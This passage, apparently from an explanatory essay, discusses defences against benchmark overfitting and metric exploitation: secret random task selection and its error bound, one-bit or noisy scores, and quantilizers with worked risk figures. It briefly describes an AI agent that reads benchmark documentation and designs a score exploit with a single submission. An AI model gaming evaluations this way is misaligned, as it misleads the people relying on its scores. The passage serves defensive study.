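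An evaluator can also keep the choice of tasks secret and random. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer who wants a high score. The developer has no reason to work on anything beyond a fixed, published set of tasks, but if the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret set, the developer does best by training for every task that might plausibly come up. This remedy relies on the developer reasoning about the test, so it suits informed search unusually well.

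It weakens with use, because each round shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues prove that if the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter, the resulting loss in average performance is at most 4*B* × *m* / (*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far, *F* is the number of possible tasks, and *B* is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. With scores from 0 to 1, 1,000 possible tasks and ten revealed in each round, the limit is 0.36 after ten rounds. After 34 rounds it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing, because the loss can't be larger than 1 anyway. The evaluator can slow this by using fewer tasks per round, but the scores then become noisier. In the long run, the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task that cover what the old ones missed.

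### Fewer and less precise scores

One-bit feedback is a precaution that limits how much of the validation data can get into a recipe, and it did not reduce the performance of Bertran and colleagues' agents. An evaluator could also add random noise to each score, but a searcher can cut independent noise to a tenth by submitting the same model 100 times and averaging the results. Noise is therefore useful only together with a limit on submissions, and in Anthropic's April study, only very tight limits helped.

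These measures limit what a searcher can learn from scores, but not what it can learn elsewhere. An agent that reads in the benchmark's documentation that every answer is a whole number below 100 can design an exploit without seeing any scores, and needs only one submission to use it.

### Choosing at random among good ordinary recipes

A developer can also avoid extreme recipes by not picking the top scorer. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed starting from a base distribution of options that people consider reasonably safe, such as the recipes experienced developers normally try. A quantilizer ranks these options by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, weighting each option by its base probability. With 1,000 equally likely recipes and *q* = 5%, it picks one of the best 50.

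This makes each option at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, **expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution**. Suppose one ordinary recipe in 10,000 is an exploit. With *q* = 5%, the chance of choosing an exploit is at most 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. If the developer instead keeps the top scorer of 1,000 random recipes, the chance that at least one of them is an exploit is 9.5%, and that exploit would probably score highest.

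Keeping the best of 20 random draws also multiplies the risk by at most 20, but the quantilizer scores higher on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, its choice averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for the best of 20 draws. The best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2, so a developer who limits the risk to a factor of 20 gives up a good deal of performance.

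The guarantee doesn't depend on what the metric rewards, so it holds even if an agent that understands the metric ranks the recipes. It fails if the agent also writes them, because they no longer come from the ordinary distribution. If a fifth of the agent's recipes are exploits, the limit on the chance of choosing one is 20 × 20%, or 400%, which is no limit at all. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to restrict the agent to recipes that people would have tried anyway, which excludes nearly all edge solutions, including the real advances.
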